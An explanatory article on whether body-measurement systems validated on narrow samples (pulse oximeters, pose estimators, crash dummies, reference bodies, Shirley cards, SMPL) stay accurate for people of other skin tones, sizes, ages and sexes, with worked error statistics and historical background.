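# Subgroup Validity in Body Measurement: Whether Accuracy Tested on a Narrow Population Holds for Other Bodies

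## What subgroup validity means and how it is measured

A measurement system has subgroup validity for a group of people if it is accurate enough for its purpose within that group, not just on average across everyone tested. The idea applies to any device or program that measures human bodies, such as pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light into the skin; crash test dummies, which stand in for car occupants; and pose estimation software, which finds the positions of body joints in images. Developers often check such systems on a few dozen people or fewer. The only way to know whether the results hold for people of another size, age or skin tone is to measure it.

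In *Performance of a Wearable Ring in Controlled Hypoxia* (2024), Mastrototaro, Leabman and colleagues tested a ring-shaped pulse oximeter for its maker, Movano Health. Eleven volunteers breathed gas mixtures that lowered their blood oxygen in steps, while the researchers drew arterial blood and compared its oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen) with the ring's reading. The ring's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, was 2.1 percentage points, within the 3.5-point limit in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance.

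The ring passed its test on eleven healthy non-smokers aged 22 to 34, who kept their hands still on arm boards. The researchers excluded anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, and anyone with asthma, sleep apnoea, or heart or lung disease. Yet they list asthma, sleep apnoea, heart failure and chronic lung disease among the conditions that make oxygen checks at home worthwhile. Four of the eleven had dark skin, and the error for them was 1.8 points or less. The test therefore offers a little evidence that the ring works on dark skin, but none on whether it works for a heavy sixty-year-old with lung disease.

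### Errors against a reference

Metric Views' *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2024) quotes the standard definition of a measuring system as one or more measuring instruments, often with other devices. In body measurement, software is also part of the system. For example, a video system for analysing gait consists of cameras, a pose estimator and the code that turns joint positions into angles, and a mistake at any stage can make the angle wrong.

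To find the error, researchers compare the system with a reference measurement that they have more reason to trust. For an oximeter, the reference is a blood sample. For video, it is usually a laboratory system that tracks reflective markers on the skin. The reference can also be wrong. Bland and Altman (1986) point out in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* that if the old method varies from one repeat to the next, even a perfect new method will disagree with it.

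Write eᵢ for the error on person i, the system's value minus the reference value, and n for the number of people. Then:

- Mean error: ē = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Root-mean-square error: RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]
- Standard deviation of the errors: s = √[Σ(eᵢ − ē)² / (n − 1)]
- Limits of agreement: ē − 1.96s to ē + 1.96s

The mean error shows whether measurements consistently read high or low, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. The RMSE squares each error before averaging, so errors don't cancel and large ones count more. The limits of agreement give the range in which about 95% of individual errors should fall if the errors are roughly normally distributed.

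In the following invented data set, an oximeter measures eight people in group A and four in group B, once each. Errors are in percentage points.

| | Errors | Mean error | RMSE | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.0 | 0.71 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Group B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| Everyone | all twelve | 1.2 | 2.20 | −2.6 to 5.0 |

For group B the squared errors are 4, 9, 16 and 25. They add up to 54, so their mean is 13.5 and the group's RMSE is the square root of that, 3.67. Group A adds only 4 to the sum of squares, so the RMSE for everyone is the square root of 58/12, or 2.20.

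In a large sample, RMSE² is very nearly ē² + s². *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a systematic review, pooled eight studies of people with dark skin and found a mean error (ē) of 1.11 points and a standard deviation (s) of 1.52. The square root of 1.11² + 1.52² is 1.88, which is the review's RMSE, and 1.11 ± 1.96 × 1.52 gives its limits of agreement, −1.87 to 4.09.

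Many papers report a correlation coefficient instead, and it answers a different question. Bland and Altman compared two meters for peak breathing flow on 17 people and found a correlation of 0.94. The limits of agreement nevertheless ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, too wide for clinical use. Two instruments can rank people in almost the same order and still disagree badly about each of them. (The 17 were Bland's colleagues and family, and the paper is frank that they represent no defined population.)

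Subgroup figures are also less certain than pooled ones because they rest on fewer people. Bland and Altman put the standard error of each limit of agreement at roughly √(3s²/n). For the four people in group B, the upper limit of 6.0 therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 9.6. Similarly, a good result in the ring trial's four dark-skinned volunteers does not rule out a sizeable error in other dark-skinned people.

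None of these statistics counts missing readings. At the base of the finger, Mastrototaro and colleagues got 236 usable readings from the ring and lost 78 to dropped signals or readings that did not stabilize. A disparity, meaning a difference between groups in how well a system works, can appear in the success rate as well as in the error.

### Accurate on average, in each group, or equally

By the FDA's limit of 3.5 points, the hypothetical oximeter is accurate on average, with a pooled RMSE of 2.20, but not in every group, because its RMSE in group B is 3.67.

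If the engineers subtract two points from every reading in group B, the errors there become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the RMSE falls to 1.87. The oximeter is now accurate in each group but not equally accurate across groups, because group B's RMSE is still more than two and a half times group A's. Equality does not guarantee accuracy either. If the engineers had instead left group B's readings uncorrected and degraded group A's until its RMSE was also 3.67, the RMSEs would be equal but the oximeter would be inaccurate in both groups.

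The kind of accuracy that matters depends on the use. A patient needs a device that is accurate enough for people like her, whatever its error in other groups. A researcher who compares groups also needs the mean errors to match, even if each is small enough for clinical use. If a video system overstates knee bend by four degrees only in heavier people, a study of weight and gait will show a four-degree difference where none exists.

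Whether a device is equally accurate for two groups also depends on the statistic used. Both groups can have an RMSE of 2 points, one because every reading is 2 points too high and the other because the readings scatter around the correct value. Subtracting 2 points corrects the first group's readings, as long as the device can identify who belongs to that group, but a fixed correction can't reduce the scatter in the second.

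A limit on the RMSE also doesn't settle whether a device is good enough for a particular decision. Someone in group B whose true saturation is 88% would usually see a reading between 89% and 94%. If a nurse acts only on readings of 92% or below, a reading of 93% or 94% would lead the nurse to miss a patient who needs help. For this reason, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, which tested five oximeters on 903 intensive-care patients in England, measured how often each device missed low oxygen as well as its mean error.

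### What a pose estimator measures

Unlike an oximeter, which returns one number, a pose estimator returns a list of keypoints for each person it finds in a photograph or video frame. Each keypoint has a horizontal and a vertical position in pixels and usually a confidence score. One widely used set has 17 keypoints: the nose, and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Most users want something computed from these points. Markerless motion capture typically combines several camera views to place each joint in three dimensions.

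Angles come from geometry. With the hip at H, the knee at K and the ankle at A, the knee angle is

θ = arccos[ (H − K) · (A − K) / (|H − K| |A − K|) ]

A small error in locating a joint can change the computed angle by several degrees. If a straight leg has a thigh and a shank of 40 cm each and the software places the knee 2 cm too far forward, each segment tilts by about 2.9 degrees and the computed knee angle drops from 180 to about 174 degrees. If the size of the misplacement varies with body shape, so does the error in the angle.

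Gait clinics use such angles, along with step length and walking speed, to follow patients after a stroke or an operation. Fall detectors look for a body that drops quickly and stays near the floor. Fitness apps count repetitions and judge squat depth, and driver-monitoring systems can follow the head, shoulders and hands for signs of inattention. An error of six degrees at the knee could change a gait report but would hardly affect a fall alarm, whose serious failure is not detecting the person at all. The same pose estimator can be valid for a group in one use and invalid for that group in another. The reference also changes. People in ordinary photographs wear no markers, so researchers score keypoints by their distance from the points human annotators clicked.

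### How researchers sort people into groups

Every claim about a subgroup depends on the measurement used to sort people into groups. For skin tone, that measurement is unsettled. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (Lipnick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied several methods to a cohort of 789 adults and counted how many each method classified as dark.

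| Definition of "dark" | Share of the cohort |
|---|---|
| Types V and VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, as observers perceived them | 26% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| The three darkest tones on the Monk scale | 16% |
| Individual typology angle below −30° | 14% |
| Individual typology angle below −50° | 7% |

The individual typology angle (ITA) comes from an instrument. A colorimeter or spectrophotometer held against the skin reads its colour as three numbers: L* for lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* for green to red, and b* for blue to yellow. Then

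ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180/π

Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. With L* = 35 and the same b*, the ITA is −45°, which counts as dark. The formula has no term for a*, so it does not account for redness. The result also depends on where on the body the operator takes the measurement. In the same cohort, Lipnick and colleagues found that 14% of people had an ITA below −30° at the forehead, 5% at the inner upper arm and under 1% at the palm side of the fingertip.

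Measured skin tone also depends on the device. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured 52 foreheads with two commercial instruments. The readings correlated at 0.91, yet one instrument read on average 36 degrees darker than the other. As Bland and Altman warned, a high correlation does not show that two instruments agree. Two of the 52 people fell below −50° on one device, and nine did on the other. The gap between the instruments was wider on light skin than on dark. In this field, a measurement is called objective if no human judged the colour, even if nobody has established that the reading is correct.

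Race is easier to record than skin pigmentation, which hospitals do not routinely measure, so clinicians rely on self-reported race, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*. Among 37 oximetry studies in the review *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, 11 classified people by ancestry and one used a spectrophotometer. Self-reported race can matter in studies of how hospitals treat people, for example, but it is a poor indicator of how skin absorbs light. In the study by Lipnick and colleagues, ITAs ranged from −76° to 39° among participants who identified as Black or African American and from −32° to 59° among white participants. Perceived race, which an annotator guesses from a photograph, introduces the annotator's error as well.

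The Fitzpatrick scale began as a measure of how skin reacts to sun. According to Norton, in *Skin pigmentation, race and ethnicity*, it had four categories until 1988, when two more were added for darker skin. The scale is meant to be used in an interview. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, dermatologists asked patients how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and used the answer to assign a type from I to VI. Oximeter laboratories commonly assign Fitzpatrick types by having a staff member compare the volunteer's forehead with a printed colour chart instead.

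Whether a study includes enough dark-skinned people can depend on how skin color is classified. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024), in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, worked under FDA guidance that required at least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15% of the sample, whichever was larger, but did not define "darkly pigmented". The volunteers for all 11 devices met the quota when classified by perceived Fitzpatrick type, but those for nine of the 11 fell short when the criterion was an individual typology angle (ITA) below −30°.

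The Monk Skin Tone scale, from the sociologist Ellis Monk and Google, has ten shades and measures only colour. It covered the widest range from light to dark of the three visual scales that Lipnick and colleagues compared, and 77% of the people in its three darkest tones had an ITA below −30°, compared with 51% of those perceived as Fitzpatrick types V and VI. Users still have to match skin to the scale by eye, and they need a good print of it. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) notes that the shade people pick varies systematically with the region they come from. In photographs, lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports from earlier experiments.

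Grouping people loosely usually makes a disparity look smaller. Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points high on skin with an ITA below −30° and 1 point high on everyone else, a gap of 2 points. Only about half of the people whom observers call Fitzpatrick type V or VI have skin that dark, so the mean error in that group would be about 2 points. An audit by perceived type would show a gap of about 1 point instead of 2.

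In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) audited a program that labels facial expressions, using one set of web photographs but grouping the faces by skin tone in two ways. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, in a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both false alarms and misses, was 0.050 with ITA and 0.080 with a method based on lightness and hue. They suspect that the larger figure is closer to the truth because ITA sorted faces badly under uneven lighting. They may be right, but the lightness-and-hue method put only 52 of the 2,864 test images in its dark group, spread over eight expressions, and chance alone could produce a difference of this size. They also set the ITA cut-off for "dark" at 30°, which is 60° lighter than the usual −30°.

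Fixed categories can also hide the people a system serves worst, who may straddle a boundary or make up a small part of one group. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) instead use an algorithm to choose the cut-offs that make outcomes differ most between groups. Such a search will find some gap even in noise, so its cut-offs need to be checked on new data. Shilova and colleagues compared two sets of face images and found similar patterns in both.

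Studies usually group participants by body type using body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. BMI needs only a scale and a tape measure, but it leaves out most of the body features that affect a camera or a strap. A person of 1.70 m and 90 kg and a person of 1.85 m and 107 kg both have a BMI of 31, although their limbs differ in length. BMI also does not separate muscle from fat or show where the fat lies. Of two people with the same BMI, one may carry fat around the abdomen and the other on the hips and thighs, which changes how much tissue covers the hip joint that a pose estimator has to locate. If a study finds no difference between BMI groups, it may have mixed bodies on which the system does well with bodies on which it does badly. Waist and hip circumference, limb lengths or a body scan describe shape better but take more time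 with each participant.

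## Who was measured: the history of standard bodies

Body mass index comes from the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who noticed in the 1830s that adults' weight rises roughly with the square of their height. The physiologist Ancel Keys gave the ratio its present name in 1972, after he and his colleagues had tested it on more than 7,000 men, but no women, in five countries. In *Sur l'homme* (1835), Quetelet also proposed the average man, a figure with the mean value of every trait in a population, and he came to regard real people as imperfect copies of it.

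Quetelet's best-known evidence was a table of chest sizes for 5,738 Scottish soldiers, which an Edinburgh medical journal had printed in 1817. Most of the chests measured close to 40 inches, and the sizes followed the bell curve that astronomers used for errors of observation. Quetelet argued that if a clumsy person measured one soldier's chest 5,738 times, the results would look much the same. On this view, the mean is the true value and the differences between men are a kind of error. The soldiers were in the table because the militia had already measured them, and nobody had chosen them to represent Scotland or humanity.

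The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that a body made of averages might be impossible. If you average the sides of several right-angled triangles, you generally don't get a right-angled triangle. For example, averaging a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and one with sides 5, 12 and 13 gives sides of 4, 8 and 9, but 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81. Bodies have similar constraints, since a leg's volume depends on both its length and its girth.

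### The Air Force looks for an average man

A century later, *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) tested whether the average man existed, using the records of 4,063 men from a 1950 survey of US Air Force flying personnel. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, picked ten measurements useful for designing clothes from about 130 on file. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if it fell within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range that included the middle 25 to 30% of the men for most measurements. He then took the measurements one at a time and dropped everyone outside the range.

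| Measurement added | "Average" range (cm) | Men remaining | Expected if measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 174–178 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 97–101 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 84–87 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 82–85 | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 163–167 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference, seated | 104–109 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 37–39 | 6 | 0.7 |
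| Waist circumference | 79–84 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 55–58 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 70–73 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column multiplies together the share of all 4,063 men who were average on each measurement. The share of men who actually remained was higher than this product through the ninth step, because men with large chests tend to have large waists, but no one remained after the tenth.

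This result is partly arithmetic, because ten successive criteria that each exclude most of the men will leave very few, and a wider range would have left more. Daniels called any definition of "approximately average" arbitrary. But even the men who remained longest were not average in every dimension. When Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of the last two, 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population, 29 below it and 9 above.

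He advised designing for a range of sizes. A doorway only as high as the average man would make about half the men stoop, while one of 6 feet 1 inch would be high enough for 95% of them. He had no table for problems that involved several measurements at once, because the possible combinations were nearly endless, so he gave engineers the laboratory's telephone number.

*The End of Average* (2016), by Todd Rose, tells a popular version of the story that begins with pilots crashing in cockpits built for the average man of the 1920s and ends with adjustable seats. Daniels doesn't mention crashes, and he brings up cockpits only to say that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result as clothing measurements. His elimination exercise provides evidence about bodies but not about accidents, though the Air Force may still have had good reasons to change its cockpits. Daniels expected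 the same outcome in almost any group of people, but he had tested only men who had already been selected for flying.

### One body for calculating radiation doses

Designing for a range works for doorways, but health physicists, who protect people from radiation, needed a single number for each organ. The dose to an organ is

D = E / m

where E is the radiation energy that the organ absorbs and m is the organ's mass. A safety officer can't weigh a living worker's liver, so m has to be an assumption, and two laboratories can't compare their doses unless they assume the same thing.

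Physiologists had used a 70 kg "standard man", modelled on a typical Western adult male, since at least the 1920s, according to *The reference individual of radiation protection* (1995). In 1949 health physicists from the United States, Britain and Canada met at Chalk River and agreed on a version for radiation work. This version listed masses for 25 organs and tissues, amounts for 15 chemical elements, and some figures for water, breathing and digestion.

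In 1963, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends dose limits, set up a task group to revise this figure. ICRP's *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man* (1975) defines Reference Man as a Caucasian aged 20 to 30 who weighs 70 kg, is 170 cm tall, lives in a temperate climate and has the habits of a Western European or North American. Many writers date this definition to 1974.

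The task group compiled Reference Man from published studies of many different people, so the figure has no sample size of its own. The group's instructions gave priority to the typical radiation worker, which helps explain why it chose a young man. The instructions also called for data on the variation among workers and on differences by age, sex and habits, with particular emphasis on fetuses, infants and children. The group collected some data on women and children, mostly anatomical, but set few reference values for them.

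The standard lasted because other tools came to depend on it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the task group's data to build a phantom, a mathematical model of the body for computer simulations of where radiation deposits its energy. In 1995 an updated version was still the basis for organ doses in nuclear medicine. The risk estimates that researchers had drawn from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also relied on it.

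In 2001 ICRP approved the new reference values in its Publication 89, which cover both sexes at six ages from newborn to adult. The new reference man is larger than the previous one, at 176 cm and 73 kg, and the reference woman is 163 cm and 60 kg. These values can be used to roughly estimate the error from using one body for everyone. The reference thyroid weighs 20 g in men and 17 g in women, so the same absorbed energy gives the woman's thyroid a dose about 18% higher. The liver weighs 1,800 g in men and 1,400 g in women, so the difference is about 29%.

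The new values still came from Western Europeans and North Americans. ICRP chose these populations because researchers had studied them well and it considered them similar enough to combine without rescaling. It also needed organ masses that added up to a plausible whole body. When it compared the results with data from China, India and Japan, many organ masses were close, but the average Chinese man had only about half the reference amount of fat, which matters for some radioactive substances. ICRP left national authorities free to substitute local values, and for a person who has already been exposed, it recommends using that person's own measurements where they exist.

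Asian researchers had been collecting local values for some time. In a 1998 report, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, noted that even the most recent reference data depended heavily on European and North American studies. For a companion IAEA volume, researchers in Bangladesh took eleven body measurements in nine age groups and found that Reference Man's values were systematically higher than their own. Some teaching material still uses the old definition, although it has been replaced. *Reference man*, a page from the University of Groningen's radiation-protection academy, describes a young white adult of 70 kg and 170 cm, and warns that a real person may differ greatly.

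### Limb weights from eight cadavers

To calculate the load on a hip or knee from a recording of someone walking, movement researchers need the mass of each part of the leg. They can't weigh those parts separately on a living person, so anatomists used dead bodies. Wilhelm Braune and Otto Fischer, in Leipzig, published figures from three frozen cadavers in 1889.

Wilfrid Dempster, an anatomist at the University of Michigan, raised the number of bodies dissected to eight. His report for the US Air Force, *Space requirements of the seated operator* (1956), which most researchers cite as Dempster 1955, was about how much room a seated man needs to reach and move his controls. For the part on mass, Dempster cut up the bodies of men who had died between the ages of 52 and 83. He weighed each segment, balanced it to find its centre of mass and swung it like a pendulum to find how strongly it resists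 rotation. He used the bodies he could get, and acknowledged that the men were older and lighter than the military population the Air Force cared about.

Dempster's figures reached gait laboratories largely through David Winter's textbook *Biomechanics and Motor Control of Human Movement*, which gives them as fractions of body mass: 10% for a thigh, 4.65% for a shank and 1.45% for a foot. Two widely used motion-analysis programs, Visual3D and Vicon's Plug-in Gait, use fractions from this line of work as defaults. In an 80 kg person, these fractions give a mass of 12.9 kg for one leg. The defaults don't adjust for a person who carries more weight on the legs than Dempster's men did.

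To hold a leg out straight, the hip muscles must supply a turning force, or moment, of

M = m × g × d

where m is the mass of the leg, g is gravitational acceleration and d is the horizontal distance from the hip to the leg's centre of mass. If the leg really weighs a quarter more than the table implies, the calculated moment will be a fifth too low. The error is usually smaller when the foot is on the ground, because the force from the ground, which a plate in the floor can measure, then dominates the calculation. Joint angles don't depend on segment mass at all. A motion-capture system can therefore measure a heavy person's knee angle correctly and still get the forces wrong.

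In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Zatsiorsky and his colleagues used gamma-ray scans to estimate segment masses in 100 young men and 15 young women, and Paolo de Leva adapted their results for general use in 1996. Data from living subjects are better than data from elderly cadavers, but 15 physically fit women are a small sample on which to base a standard for all women.

### A family of crash dummies

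Engineers who test cars have to build their standard body as a physical dummy. General Motors introduced its Hybrid III dummy in 1976. *Hybrid III* (1977) traces the design to a 1973 General Motors dummy made under contract with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The 1976 dummy added a neck, chest and knee covering designed to respond to a blow as human ones do.

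In 1980 the US Department of Transportation asked researchers for better measurements to use in designing dummies. *Development of Anthropometrically Based Design Specifications for an Advanced Adult Anthropomorphic Dummy* (Schneider, Robbins and colleagues, 1983) quotes the request. The mid-sized male dummy's dimensions at the time came mainly from an engineering standard, whose data engineers had assembled in the late 1960s from ordinary body measurements. The department conceded that it didn't fully know how well such measurements applied to someone sitting in a car.

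Schneider and colleagues also explain why dummies come in the sizes they do. One dummy for everyone would be cheap but would not show how results change with body size. They proposed bracketing the population with small and large dummies, using height and weight as the two critical dimensions. In the US survey they used, a woman at the 5th percentile, smaller than about 95% of women, was 151 cm and 47 kg, and a man at the 95th was 187 cm and 102 kg. They considered but rejected an international standard, because most of the foreign data came from soldiers and a new survey would have cost too much.

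Their project selected volunteers for four body sizes and took seat casts from a mid-sized woman. It ended with three finished body shells, for a small female, a mid-sized male and a large male. The Hybrid III family has the same three adults. Saul, Pritz and colleagues (1998), in a paper evaluating the family's child and small female dummies, give the sizes, here in metric units:

| Hybrid III adult | Weight (kg) | Sitting height (cm) | Estimated stature (cm) |
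|---|---|---|---|
| Small female, 5th percentile | 49 | 79 | 150 |
| Mid-sized male, 50th percentile | 78 | 88 | 174 |
| Large male, 95th percentile | 101 | 93 | 186 |

(Stature is a loose notion for a dummy built to sit. An appendix to the same paper gives the small female's as 143 cm.)

A woman of average size falls between the first two rows. ICRP's reference woman, for example, is 13 cm taller and 11 kg heavier than the small female dummy. Engineers can interpolate between two dummies only if the response changes smoothly with size and sex makes no difference beyond size. In this family, the small dummy is female and the mid-sized one is male, so size and sex change together.

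The engineer Sam Alderson's VIP series of crash-test dummies included a small female in 1966, according to *Every possible avenue for human safety has been addressed by this company*, a history by Humanetics, the main dummy manufacturer. The belief that the industry had no female dummies until recently is therefore a myth. US safety rules did not use the small Hybrid III female until 2000, according to Edmunds' *The Female Dummy*.

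The Hybrid III 5th percentile female crash-test dummy began with a 1987 contract from the US Centers for Disease Control to Ohio State University. Air bags were being introduced quickly, and their effects on people who were not mid-sized men had to be tested. Critics often call the dummy a scaled-down man, and they are mostly right. Saul and colleagues, several of them NHTSA staff, say it is "essentially" that, and Humanetics' *Hybrid III 5th Female* lists the scaled-down male design as a key feature.

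But the engineers did not simply shrink everything. Mertz, Irwin and colleagues (1989), in *Size, Weight and Biomechanical Impact Response Requirements for Adult Size Small Female*, took the lengths and weights of the body segments from surveys of the US adult population. They calculated the other dimensions so that each segment kept the density of the matching part of the male dummy. If λ is the ratio of the new dummy to the old one, constant density means

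λ(mass) = λ(length) × λ(breadth) × λ(depth)

The small female dummy has 63% of the mid-sized male dummy's weight and 89% of its sitting height. If breadth and depth shrink equally, each must be √(0.63 / 0.89), or about 84% of the male value. The resulting torso has the right weight and length for a small woman, but its cross-section keeps the man's proportions, and the calculation doesn't account for the shape of a woman's pelvis or chest.

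Engineers also used scaling to set the tests for the small female dummy. They judge whether a dummy is lifelike by hitting it and checking whether its response stays within a corridor, a band drawn from human data. For the small female's chest, they swing a 14 kg pendulum into the breastbone at 6.7 metres per second and plot force against compression. There was too little data on small women to draw the corridors, so the engineers scaled the male ones. A dummy that stays inside them responds like a correctly scaled man. It would also respond like a woman if men and women differed only in size and mass, but these tests cannot show whether they do.

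Later upgrades added features for particular dangers. Humanetics (2020) lists one in 1991 for testing whether an occupant slides under the lap belt, and another in 1997 for air bags that inflate against a driver sitting close to the wheel.

### Shirley cards

Kodak's standard for skin colour was a picture of one woman at a time. Each printer the company supplied to photo laboratories came with a Shirley card, which showed a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothes next to colour patches and a grey scale. A technician printed Kodak's negative of the picture, compared the print with the card and adjusted the printer until the two matched. The aim was for a roll of film to give similar colours in any laboratory.

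Accounts differ on who Shirley was. In ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), the media scholar Lorna Roth, who interviewed Kodak staff over many years, dates the first model to the 1940s and suggests that she worked at Kodak or was married to someone who did. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* names her as Shirley Page, a Kodak employee, and dates the card to the 1950s. NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin Tone Standard* (2014) describes its reporters' unsuccessful search for her, which lasted months. The accounts agree that the early models were white.

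Many cards carried the word "normal". In most retellings it is a comment on the woman's skin, but it may have described the exposure. Bob Shanebrook, who wrote *Making KODAK Film*, explains in *NPR story on Kodak Shirley Negatives*, posting as laser, that Kodak supplied the negatives in sets made at normal, over and under exposure. Whichever meaning was intended, a technician who followed the instructions would have tuned the printer to light skin.

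Retellings also tend to blame the card for faults in the film. The card helped to set the printer's colour balance, but no printer setting can recover detail that the film never recorded. *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (Roth, 2009) traces the problem to film emulsions and, later, to the design of digital cameras. Film can record only a limited range of tones from dark to light. In Kodak's school graduation photographs from 1950s Rochester, New York, dark-skinned children's features disappeared and light-skinned children were overexposed whenever they shared a frame. Individual portraits came out much better, because the photographer could adjust for each child.

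Parents complained, so Kodak knew of the problem early. But the executives Roth interviewed credited the improvement in the 1960s and 1970s to a chocolate company that couldn't show the difference between milk and dark chocolate, and to furniture makers whose wood grains looked wrong. This is the most repeated part of the story, and it rests on executives' memories rather than laboratory records. It is plausible, since large advertising accounts give a company a reason to act, but it doesn't show that the complaints about skin had no effect.

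Another member of Shanebrook's forum, who posts as Photo Engineer, recalls an internal set of Shirleys with three different skin tones. If that memory is right, Kodak's researchers tested their film on a wider range of people than appeared on the cards customers received. Kodak produced cards with an African, a Caucasian and an Asian woman in 1996 and 1997, though Roth describes all three as rather pale in her ZUM essay. The cards were slow to circulate, probably because laboratories were used to the old ones.

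### Body scans and the average body in software

Newer standard bodies are data files, which people can copy faster than they can build a dummy. Around 2000, the US Air Force and a group of companies, including car and clothing makers, paid for the Civilian American and European Surface Anthropometry Resource (CAESAR). A NATO working group on body scanning helped plan it. Staff scanned about 2,400 people in the United States and Canada and 2,000 in the Netherlands and Italy. All were aged 18 to 65 and wore close-fitting clothes. The planners chose the Netherlands for its tall population and Italy for its shorter one.

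CAESAR corrected several faults of the older standards. It covered civilians, included many women, and recorded the whole surface of the body instead of a list of lengths and girths. Its American sample also had recruitment targets by age, sex and race. But it left out children and anyone over 65, and it had no sites in Africa, Asia or South America.

In 2015 Matthew Loper and colleagues at Industrial Light & Magic and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems used these scans to build SMPL, a body model that became standard in software for estimating pose and shape from images. They learned its range of body shapes from about 1,700 scans of men and 2,100 of women. They used separate scans of 20 men and 20 women in many poses to model how skin and muscle move as a person bends.

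SMPL describes the surface of the body as 6,890 points. In its common form, a person's shape in a neutral pose is

T(β) = T̄ + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β₁₀S₁₀

Here T̄ is the average body in the training scans. Each S is a pattern of change across the surface, such as the one that makes a body taller, and each β sets how much of that pattern to add. The software can estimate the ten β values from a photograph, and the model then calculates the joint positions from the surface shape. These positions are also estimates, because nobody observed the joints directly.

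If all ten numbers are zero, the result is the average body, much as Quetelet imagined it. Unlike Quetelet, SMPL treats departures from the average as real features of a person. But it can only represent departures that combine the ten patterns, which reflect the variation common among the people scanned. Programs that fit SMPL to a photograph usually also penalize large values of β, because a single picture leaves much of the body's shape uncertain. When the evidence is weak, the penalty pulls the estimate towards T̄, most strongly for people far from the CAESAR average.

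Some of SMPL's developers later acknowledged that CAESAR was too narrow. In 2020 Ahmed Osman, Timo Bolkart and Michael Black published a successor called STAR. They added about 10,000 scans to the training data, all taken in the United States for SizeUSA, a survey made for the country's clothing industry. The larger sample helped the model fit people outside its training data.

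## Why accuracy can change from one body to another

A narrow test sample misleads only if the measurement depends on a trait the sample lacked. For pulse oximeters, the best-documented such trait is skin pigment, although the physics at first suggests that pigment should make no difference.

### Light through pigmented skin

A fingertip oximeter shines red light, at a wavelength of about 660 nanometres (nm), and infrared light, at about 900 nm, through the finger to a detector. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin that carries it. In the infrared the difference is smaller and runs the other way. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the detector receives a large steady amount of light with a small ripple on top. Engineers call the ripple AC and the steady part DC. The device calculates

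R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

and R rises as the arterial blood loses oxygen.

To turn R into a saturation, the manufacturer runs a low-oxygen test on volunteers, like the one for Movano's ring, and fits a line to the pairs of R and saturation in arterial blood:

saturation = C₁ − C₂ × R

With C₁ = 110 and C₂ = 25 (rounded values for illustration), an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 1.0 gives 85%. The device applies the same two constants to every patient.

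Melanin, the main skin pigment, doesn't vary with the pulse, so if it lets through a fifth of the red light, AC and DC both fall to a fifth and their ratio stays the same. This holds exactly for a single wavelength, but oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones, so the light that gets through dark skin has a longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at those longer wavelengths, so the red AC shrinks relative to the red DC, which lowers R and raises the oxygen reading.

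Suppose a red LED emits equal amounts of light at two wavelengths, and each pulse dims the shorter by 1.2% and the longer by 0.9%. The detector measures the average, 1.05%. If the infrared also dims by 1.05%, R (the ratio of red to infrared dimming) is 1 and the reading is 85%. If pigment then lets through 10% of the shorter wavelength and 20% of the longer, the longer one contributes twice as much light, so the red light dims by (1.2 + 2 × 0.9) / 3, or 1.0%. R falls to 0.95 and the reading rises to about 86%, although the blood hasn't changed. The error grows at low saturation, where there is more haemoglobin without oxygen. A similar shift in the infrared has little effect because the absorption curves are nearly flat there.

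Changing the mix of volunteers used to calibrate a pulse oximeter moves the error from one group to another without removing it. According to Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, about 85% of the volunteers are usually light-skinned, so the calibration constants already allow for the effect of light skin. If a manufacturer calibrated the same device mostly on dark-skinned people, the device would read too low on light skin.

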